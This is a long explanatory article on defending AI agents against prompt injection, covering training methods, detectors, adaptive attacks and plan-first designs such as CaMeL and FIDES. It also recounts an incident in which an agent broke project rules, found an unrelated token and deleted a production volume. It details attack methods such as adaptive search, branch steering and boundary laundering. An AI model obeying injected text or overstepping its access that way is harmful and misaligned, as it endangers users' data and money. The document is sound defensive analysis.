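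Written rules are weaker than limits on access. Crane's project had rules against destructive commands, and the agent broke them even though they were in its context. Limits can also have gaps. Railway's 48-hour delay protected anyone who deleted a volume from the dashboard, but the agent deleted Crane's volume another way. And no limit on access would stop the assistant that adds a letter to an invoice number, because it needs that access to pay invoices.

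### Would a person have done the same?

Arguably, these are failures of access management, and the same setup would have endangered a human operator. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's response to the PocketOS accident, Abdelwahab says that the company's system treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer reported in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume and lost their production data. An employee replied that this kind of request deleted a volume immediately and permanently.

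Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the broad token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume, but it might not have suited Crane if he needed to manage the live service's domains. A token for the production environment might still have been able to delete its storage.

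The reply is right about the remedy, since a narrower token protects against a careless employee as well as an agent. But access that has been safe with employees may not be safe with agents. An employee told to delete nothing without approval would be unlikely to forget that instruction halfway through the inbox. An employee who hit a credential mismatch in staging would probably have asked a colleague before searching unrelated files for a token, so Crane's token could have sat in its file for years without causing trouble.

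## Can training and detectors stop the model from following injected text?

When an attacker plants a command in an invoice, training can teach the model to ignore it, and a separate detector can look for it before the model acts. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but the agent still has the same access.

### What training rewards

Most of the training methods start with an ordinary task, such as paying an invoice. A developer adds a command to one of the documents the model will read, such as a line telling it to forward a contract to a stranger. The methods differ in what they teach the model to do when it reads the command.

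In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions first and text from tools last. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. This suits an invoice, but an agent that applied the rule everywhere couldn't follow the instructions in a skill file.

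OpenAI built the hierarchy into later models, including gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights. In *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against injections, five kinds of fixed attack on that model succeeded an average of 47% of the time in AgentDojo (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's larger models appear much harder to attack, but the company also trains them against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, so their results don't show how much the hierarchy contributes to that resistance.

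StruQ, an academic method, turns the same idea into a simple objective. Let *x* be the context without the attack, *x*′ the same context with it, and *a* the action the model takes on *x*. Training raises

log P(*a* | *x*′)

so the model learns to do with the attack present what it would have done without it. The drawback is that the model only copies recorded actions and gets no feedback when it does something else. When He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in this way, the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the attacks in the training set. They suggest that such a model may learn to refuse or give up whenever a document contains something that sounds like an order.

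SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign use preference training, which works with pairs of responses to the same contaminated context. One response (*a*⁺) carries out the user's task and the other (*a*⁻) obeys the injection. Training widens the gap

log P(*a*⁺ | *x*′) − log P(*a*⁻ | *x*′)

so the model learns from the mistake as well as from the right answer. StruQ and SecAlign both take their injections from templates or from text that researchers wrote by hand, which becomes a weakness when an attacker writes something different.

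In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the whole task in a simulated environment and receives a score at the end. He and colleagues give a typical score:

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*)

where *U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An assistant that forwards the contract gets 0. So does one that ignores the command and then abandons the invoice, and the score gives no hint about which part of the run was at fault.

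The researchers therefore added a score for each token. They compared how likely the model would be to produce the token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it, and rewarded tokens that were more likely under the instruction to ignore it. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, completed 65% of legitimate tasks after the full training, up from 62% before it.

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, embedding injections in simulated web content and rewarding Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they sound authoritative or urgent.

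### Marking external text in the prompt

Spotlighting, which researchers at Microsoft described in 2024, needs no training. In its simplest form, the harness puts markers around each tool result, and the standing instructions tell the model to treat everything between the markers as data. A related technique, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the tool result, so the supplier's email is no longer the last thing in the context.

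Spotlighting and sandwiching are easy to add, and their effect depends on the attack. In tests on Qwen3-4B by He and colleagues, spotlighting reduced the success rate of plain commands to ignore earlier instructions from 25% to 17%. It made almost no difference against attacks that imitated the model's own role tags (46.2% without spotlighting and 45.7% with it). That fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a message's style can outweigh its tags. Across five kinds of attack, attacks succeeded on average 33% of the time with no defence, 29% with spotlighting and 17% with sandwiching.

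### What detectors do

The harness can also check each tool result before the model acts on it. Many detectors are text classifiers, which are small language models fine-tuned on both ordinary prompts and known attacks. The classifier scores the supplier's email, and the harness treats the email as an attack if the score is above a threshold.

When a detector flags an email, the simplest response is to drop the whole email, but this also removes the price that the assistant needs. In one test by He and colleagues, the PromptGuard detector cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-4B from 46% to 0.2%, but the agent then finished only 16% of users' tasks, half as many as with no detector. Someone who only wanted to delay the supplier's payment could do so by planting text that sets off the detector.

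The harness can instead keep the email and steer the model. In its browser extension, Anthropic scans all untrusted content with classifiers that look for written commands, hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When they detect an attack, the system adjusts Claude's behaviour.

Some detectors test how a model reacts to the text. DataSentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore an email, and flags the email if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise the tool results, and flags tool calls that appear in both runs. A call that doesn't depend on the user's request probably came from planted text. The second run makes the agent slower. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, He and colleagues measured an average of 12.2 seconds per task with MELON and 3.5 seconds without it.

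Anthropic runs detectors it calls probes in many of its products. They check tool results before the model acts and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table compares the earlier results for Shade's attacks, with thinking on, with the results when probes are running. Each cell again gives the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded.

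| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 0.09%; 5 of 40 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 1.46%; 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.41%; 11 of 40 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 0.46%; 3 of 14 |

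For Opus 5 in coding, the probes reduced successful attacks from about 45 to about 14 in 8,000 attempts. The effect in computer use is unclear, since all of Opus 5's failures came in one scenario. With thinking switched off, the attack success rate there rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with probes, which Anthropic attributes to a single extra success. For Mythos 5 in coding, the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from 8 to 11 with probes. A detector is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so this was probably variation between runs, which suggests that chance can change the count by three. The fall from 13 to 4 is larger than that. However, Shade developed its coding attacks on earlier models, so the result is little evidence of how the probes would perform against an attacker who practises against Opus 5 and its probes together.

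Detectors can also improve while the model stays the same. Anthropic tested its browser extension when it released Claude Opus 4.5, using an attacker that combined known techniques and was given 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improvements covered both the classifiers and the intervention that follows a flag, so the figures don't show which helped more. Anthropic described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

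In the browsing test for Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments when Anthropic switched on its full safeguards, compared with 3.7% of attempts against the model alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on this result and contrasts it with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The safeguards combine probes with a classifier on outgoing actions, so the result can't be attributed to the probes alone. With no successes in 129 environments, attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of similar environments, at 95% confidence.

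### Why most alarms may be false

Real attacks are rare among the documents an agent reads, which makes even an accurate detector produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that an agent service processes a million tool results, ten of which contain attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary results. It catches nine attacks and raises about a thousand false alarms. If π is the share of results that contain an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

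π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

which is about 0.9% here. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 110, to 0.0009%, without missing more attacks.

Whether a thousand false alarms is tolerable depends on what happens after each flag. If the harness drops every flagged result, it stops nine attacks but breaks up to a thousand honest tasks. If a person spends two minutes on each flag, catching the nine attacks takes about 34 hours of review. Only adding a warning to the model's context is much less disruptive, but the model can still follow the injected text.

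When attacks are more common, a larger share of flags are real. The invoice assistant reads 73,000 outside messages a year. If one in 10,000 is an attack, as guessed earlier, the same detector would raise about 73 false alarms a year and catch six or seven attacks. The manager could look at 80 flags a year, but she might stop reading them carefully if eleven out of twelve were false alarms.

### An attacker who adapts

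A detector that catches 90% of attacks would offer little protection against an attacker who could find the ones it misses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could observe the result of each attempt and revise the attack. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Ten of the defences were for prompt injection, and two were for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

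All of the attacks repeated a loop of proposing texts, scoring the results and using the best attempts to write the next ones. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidates at a time, and another model scored from 1 to 10 how close each one had brought the agent to the attacker's goal. The search continued for up to 800 attempts per case. The researchers also trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, used a method that calculates which wording changes would help, and ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

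The table gives results for 80 cases from AgentDojo, except for the last column, which shows how many legitimate tasks the agent completed on the full benchmark. The fixed attack is a standard text from the benchmark.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Legitimate tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
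| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Defences based on training did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded in 96% of cases. The trained attacker succeeded every time against StruQ, in a simpler test that required making the model print a particular phrase.

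GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how misleading a fixed test can be. The standard text never worked on it, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases without one.

The search figures count a case as a success if any of up to 800 attempts succeeded, while the fixed attack had one attempt, so they don't measure the chance that one email works. Successful searches usually needed far fewer than 800 attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of them had succeeded by the 13th attempt with no defence, and by the 46th with PIGuard.

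Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and sandwiching add no robustness. Spotlighting may have helped GPT-5 Mini, however, since the attack search succeeded in 47% of cases with it and 75% without it, although results varied a lot between runs. PIGuard was the most resistant of the classifiers, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. People were better attackers than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

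The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which is what most of the injections on public web pages seem to be.

### Is it like detecting a lie?

OpenAI makes a related argument against what it calls AI firewalling, in which a program between the agent and the outside world tries to separate attacks from ordinary content. It says these programs don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because such attacks work by misleading the reader, and detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie. For example, the attack email that OpenAI published contains a false claim of authorization, which a filter can't identify as false from the email alone.

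The texts that got past the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests support this. Many resembled routine office notes, such as a reminder about a company policy on calendar changes. A detector that flagged all such notes would also flag many honest ones.

The comparison works less well for a detector that also receives the user's request. It could flag forwarding a contract as unrelated to paying an invoice, whether or not the email's stated reason is true. But a claim that the supplier has changed banks is relevant to the payment, so the detector would need to know whether it is true. The argument also applies only to filters. It doesn't imply that models can't learn to resist injected text, and OpenAI itself credits safety training with stopping most of the attacks it knows of.

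### Newer models and stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested models and defences from 2025, and some later models have done much better against attackers who adapt. In the computer-use test, where Shade optimised its attacks against the test cases, attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, even without probes. Nasr and colleagues had allowed for such progress by comparing defences like StruQ to early work on image classifiers. In that work, training on a fixed set of attacks soon failed, but training on new attacks continually generated against the current model gave meaningful protection.

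He et al. tested their trained models against the search attack from Nasr et al., with about 250 attempts for each of 40 AgentDojo cases. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger Alibaba model, the attack succeeded in 70% of cases before training and 5% afterwards. On gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded in 92.5% before training and 10% afterwards.

These rates depend heavily on the attacker. He and colleagues generated their attacks with a 4-billion-parameter model, which is far weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search succeeded in 12.5% of cases against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 96% against a 70-billion-parameter version. Model size may explain part of the gap, but *PISmith* (2026), which trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, suggests that the attacker explains much of it. On 13 benchmarks that didn't involve agents, its attacks on the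 8-billion-parameter version succeeded 87% of the time on the first attempt and every time within ten attempts. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might also raise the success rates against their own models.

Combining defences can still make attacks succeed less often. If the model obeys an attack with probability *p* and the detector misses it with probability *m*, the attack succeeds with probability *p* × *m*, provided the two are independent. In the coding test on Opus 5, the probes cut successes to about a third, so an attacker would need an average of roughly 560 attempts per success instead of 180. Anthropic similarly argues for combining probes with a check on outgoing actions, because an attack has to get past both.

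An attacker who can practise against the whole system will look for texts that defeat every layer at once, so the layers' failures won't be independent. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors did not stop their attacks. Layers probably help more against a thief who emails the company's assistant, because the thief can't watch its tool calls or see a score for each attempt.

### Training on more attacks

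A study by He and colleagues tested whether developers protect a model better by training it on attacks from whichever automated attacker finds the most. It compared two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each attacker's collection, then attacked the copies in three ways that neither collection included. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows in how many of 40 cases the most successful of the three attacks worked.

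| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying recorded actions | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying recorded actions | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, which became the main point of press coverage, but three of the four differences were only one or two cases. Even a gap as large as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. The Llama comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of quantity, because PISmith's collection for that model was only 7% larger (1,783 attacks against 1,671).

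The study also doesn't show that training makes an agent worse than leaving it untrained, because it compares two training sets. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on an untrained Qwen3-4B. The copies of that model trained on either set were probably more robust than the original.

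He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. An automated attacker is rewarded for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it tends to reword and reuse it. Training on thousands of versions of one trick may teach the model to resist only that trick. To measure the repetition, the researchers had a language model sort the attacks into underlying strategies and rate how well those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For both attackers, the rating stopped improving early, although the number of attacks kept growing. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

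They then built an attacker that earns an extra reward when it succeeds in a way that known strategies don't explain. For Qwen3-4B, it produced 8,299 attacks, the largest collection. Agents trained on its attacks were the most robust in all four comparisons. After Qwen3-4B was trained on them with reinforcement learning, attacks on it succeeded in 8 of the 40 cases. A large collection therefore doesn't make agents less robust if its attacks are varied.

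In the full version of their method, He and colleagues also train the agent to make two checks before it acts. It checks the latest tool result for attempts to redirect the task, and it confirms that each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorized. Under the second check, a tool result can supply data for the user's goal but can't authorize a new goal. Neither check is designed to catch a false account number, because the number is data for a payment the manager requested.

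## What can be guaranteed by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data?

A model that checks its own tool calls can still misjudge them after reading a misleading email. An ordinary program can enforce a stricter rule that untrusted text never determines the next action. Suppose the harness fixed the invoice assistant's list of actions before the assistant opened the supplier's email. An instruction in the email to forward the contract would then have no effect, even if the model accepted it, because the list would contain no step for sending mail.

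*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so it recommends building agents that can do less.

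### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an early design of this kind. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the design works as follows:

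1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names, so an instruction in the email can't reach the model that has the tools. Willison allowed one exception, which is that the quarantined model may pass on a choice from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

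He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One mistake that let untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to trick the user into copying private data and pasting it into the attacker's website.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) describe several designs that restrict an agent in related ways, each with its own rule and drawback.

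| Design | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools first | The model picks its tools from the user's request, and the harness removes the rest | An attacker can still misuse the remaining tools, and the agent may later need one that is gone |
| Passing by name | The model handles tool results only as named variables | The agent can forward an email but can't summarise it or react to what it contains |
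| Two models | A quarantined model reads the variables and returns new ones | More model calls, and the quarantined model may return a false value |
| Fixed-choice answers | The planning model sees only a yes or no, or an item from a list | The agent can respond only to possibilities on the list |
| Program written first | The model writes the whole program before any data arrives | The agent can't add a step that only the data shows to be necessary |

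### CaMeL

The dual-model design has a gap wherever an action needs a value from untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains and largely welcomes their paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add an action, but can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model would then send the document there without seeing the attacker's text.

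Their system, CaMeL, adds a record of where each value came from. It begins with a planner, a model that sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools but none of the data. The planner writes a program in a restricted version of Python. For the packaging invoice, a simplified program might be:

```
invoice  = find_invoice("packaging supplier")
contract = read_file("packaging contract")
amount   = extract("total due", invoice)
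matches  = extract("does the total match? yes/no", invoice, contract)
if matches == "yes":
    pay(account=saved_payee("packaging supplier"), amount=amount)
```

Each `extract` line calls a quarantined model that has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values each new value depends on. The invoice came from outside the company, so the interpreter marks the amount as untrusted too.

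Before every tool call, the interpreter checks a policy for that tool. The company might require the account number to come from its payee records or from the manager, and allow an amount below a set limit to come from an invoice. The program above would pass. If the planner had written code to extract the account number from the invoice, the interpreter would trace the number back to the email and either stop the payment or ask the manager to approve it. It would do this even if the number was correct, because it checks only where the number came from.

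This precision prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% for CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo, but no figure for the same agent without CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment where one agent delegates to four others. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

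Most of the failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent would have added the step, but a CaMeL agent could follow only the paths its planner had anticipated. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output, because it writes the code that reads the output before the tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

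### Labels and how they combine

CaMeL's record of origins is a form of information-flow control, a computer security technique that labels data and restricts where the labelled data can go. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which applies this technique to agents without having the model write a program first.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people allowed to read the data. When the agent derives a new value from *x* and *y*, the value is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted, and its permitted readers are

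*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

so only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read the result. If the manager and the finance director may read the contract, and the manager and the supplier may read the invoice, then only the manager may read a note that draws on both.

FIDES checks the labels at the sink, just before a tool runs. One policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and the arguments that matter, are trusted. Another governs messages. If *C* is the set of people who would receive the data *a*, the tool may send it only if

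*C* ⊆ *R*(*a*)

Labelling is harder with a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context influenced its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, a simple agent that reads one untrusted email is barred from consequential actions for the rest of the task, even if the email is harmless. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results into variables, as in the dual-model design, so that the planning model's context stays trusted. It leaves trusted results visible to the planning model, which gives the model more information to plan with.

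Suppose a thief has sent the company an invoice with a false account number, and the assistant takes the number from the invoice.

| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The invoice, stored in a variable | Untrusted | Manager, sender |
| The contract, which only staff can edit | Trusted | Manager, finance director |
| Whether the total matches the contract | Untrusted, but only yes or no | Manager |
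| The account number from the invoice | Untrusted | Manager, sender |

The planning model has to see whether the total matches before it decides to pay. Costa and colleagues suggest letting answers this small influence an action, because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. If that is allowed, the decision to pay passes the check. FIDES still blocks the payment, because the account number is untrusted and that argument requires a trusted value.

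A policy that required every argument to be trusted would also block the amount, so the assistant could never pay a bill whose total it learned from the bill. FIDES can set different requirements for different arguments. For example, a policy might require the recipient of a message to be trusted but let the message's text depend on a web search. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach when they asked which source had the authority to settle each fact.

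Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. With the policy checks on, none succeeded against either FIDES or a simple agent that had labels but no variables. The two agents differed in the legitimate work they completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
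| No defence | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Labels and checks, no variables | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On average across the four sets, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, the simple agent with checks completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at using the variables.

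In this test, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the AgentDojo benchmark used it. This gives a clear test of whether the checks work, but a company would have to decide for itself which fields an outsider could influence, and it could miss one.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's main guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls stay within a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. An outsider's text can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one. In the example program, no invoice could make the assistant send an email, because no branch sends email. However, the quarantined model reads the thief's text before answering whether the total matches, and a misleading line could change its answer from "no" to "yes". Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering.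 The company would then pay an inflated bill, though to the right account.

FIDES's confidentiality guarantee, called explicit secrecy, prevents secret data from flowing directly into a place where an outsider can see it. It doesn't cover what an outsider can infer about that data from which actions the agent takes.

Neither guarantee makes the agent's answers true. An attacker's email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the manager would read that there was nothing to report. Tallam and Miller add that a summary might repeat an attacker's instruction, which the reader then carries out. In scoring their tests, Costa and colleagues excluded attacks that altered the text of a message but neither changed the agent's actions nor leaked data. They also excluded a few actions that their policies allowed. Their count of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack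 broke the policies, although some injected text still reached people.

Some tasks require what the rule forbids. If the manager asks the assistant to pay the bills listed in a file, the assistant has to follow instructions in the file to know whom to pay. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are like this, and FIDES blocked most of them, as intended. The manager could mark the file as trusted, but the assistant would then treat every line in it as if it came from her, including any that an outsider had added.

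An agent can also leak information through the pattern of its actions. Suppose the agent looks up an exchange rate on a public website once for each unpaid foreign invoice. The website's owner could count the visits and learn how many of these invoices the company has, even though no request contains anything secret. Tallam and Miller describe this kind of leak in CaMeL, along with similar leaks through error messages and timing. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would prevent such leaks, but concluded that it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

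A mistake in the interpreter can also weaken the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies. Suppose a program sets a value to "approved" and changes it to "refused" if the invoice contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is absent, the line that changes the value never runs, and the interpreter may still label "approved" as trusted, even though an outsider decided the outcome by leaving the phrase out. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL could leak information when it retried a program that a policy had stopped, because each failure reveals something about the data.

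The rest depends on the people who write the policies and approve exceptions. Someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it current, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden on users. If a policy accepts any account that appears on the shared drive, the interpreter will accept an account added by anyone who can edit a file there. When CaMeL prompts the manager to approve a payment that its policy would stop, her approval lifts the restriction, and the guarantee then depends on her judgement.

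Labels also do little to prevent the accidents described earlier. The agent at PocketOS found its token in one of the company's own files, which a labelling system would probably have marked as trusted. Costa and colleagues saw a mild case of the same problem. A user asked an agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged one suspicious by its amount, without reading the description, and changed the password. The amount was a trusted field, so every check passed.

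### When one agent instructs another

Guarantees for single agents may not hold when the agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which an orchestrating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, all three running under CaMeL without further policies. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address.

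The database agent and the orchestrator treated the line as data, and their programs didn't change. The orchestrator then included the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its planner read the planted line as an instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The same could happen if the invoice assistant passed a summary of the supplier's email to a separate payments agent.

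To prevent this, they extended CaMeL so that one agent calls another through two channels. One carries instructions that don't depend on any tool's output, and the other carries values that the receiving agent's planner can't see. They compared the versions on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with the extended version. On AssetOpsBench, the extension reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

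The 0.2% may understate the weakness, because the benchmark's attacks weren't written to exploit it. The zero is also limited, because the attacks were too weak to show what the defence adds for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero with no defence.

### Open-ended tasks

Plan-first designs do well on AgentDojo partly because its tasks are easy to plan. An agent asked to pay a named bill knows in advance that it will read the file and send the money. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. The benchmark also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, so a defence loses little by ignoring them all.

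Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test what happens without these advantages. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, paired with attackers' goals to make 560 cases. Tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve at least one useful instruction in outside content. For example, an agent might need to fetch a one-time password from an email to finish logging in. The table shows results with GPT-4o.

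| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Cases where the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 10% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter (chooses tools first) | 8% | 4.2% |
| Progent (updates tool permissions during the task) | 7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (plans first, can revise) | 30% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its zero in the last column is not evidence that it is secure.

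CaMeL's failure to complete any AgentDyn tasks may be partly due to its configuration. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for these defences, leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each set of tasks. It also classifies the 60 tasks differently, counting 12 that leave open which actions to take, 30 that leave open only a parameter, and 18 that are fully specified. If that is right, a CaMeL agent with suitable policies and tool descriptions should be able to complete some of them, though nobody appears to have tested this.

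Li and colleagues suggest that training may be the more practical defence, because Meta-SecAlign completed 55% of the tasks while attacks succeeded in 9% of cases. But their attack was a fixed text from AgentDojo, and Meta-SecAlign did badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacker. The comparison does show how much structural defences can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, which would matter to a company choosing a defence.

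### Recovering the lost work

Newer systems try to keep some of the protection without fixing the whole plan in advance. *APPA* (2026) addresses the problem that an agent's context, once untrusted, stays untrusted. When the agent has to read something risky, it starts a temporary copy of itself to read the text, so only the copy's context becomes untrusted. The copy returns an answer to the original agent in a fixed format, and the system then discards the copy.

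In the invoice case, the copy might read the email and return only an invoice number and an amount. The assistant could then look up the supplier's saved account and pay, which it could not do if it had read the email itself. The fixed format cannot carry an instruction to forward the contract, but the amount could still be false.

The researchers ran 6,600 trials on a public security benchmark and a set of company workflows. Their system completed between 64% and 91% of the work, and they observed no successful attacks in 1,320 guarded trials. The true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 0.2%, at 95% confidence, and the result holds only for the policies they tested.

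Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, guarantee less and need no plan. Their system checks where an action is going. Tools return some information in typed fields, such as the sender of an email or the recipient of a past payment, while an attacker usually writes in free text, such as the body of the email. SPILLWAY compares the destination of each action with the user's request and with the typed fields:

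1. If the user named the destination, it passes this check.
2. If a tool returned it in a typed field, and it doesn't also appear in untrusted free text, SPILLWAY allows the action.
3. Otherwise SPILLWAY refuses, unless a fixed rule covers the case or a second model, acting as a judge, approves it.

Separate rules remove text that looks like an instruction before the agent reads it. The judge is never allowed to approve a destination that appeared in the removed text.

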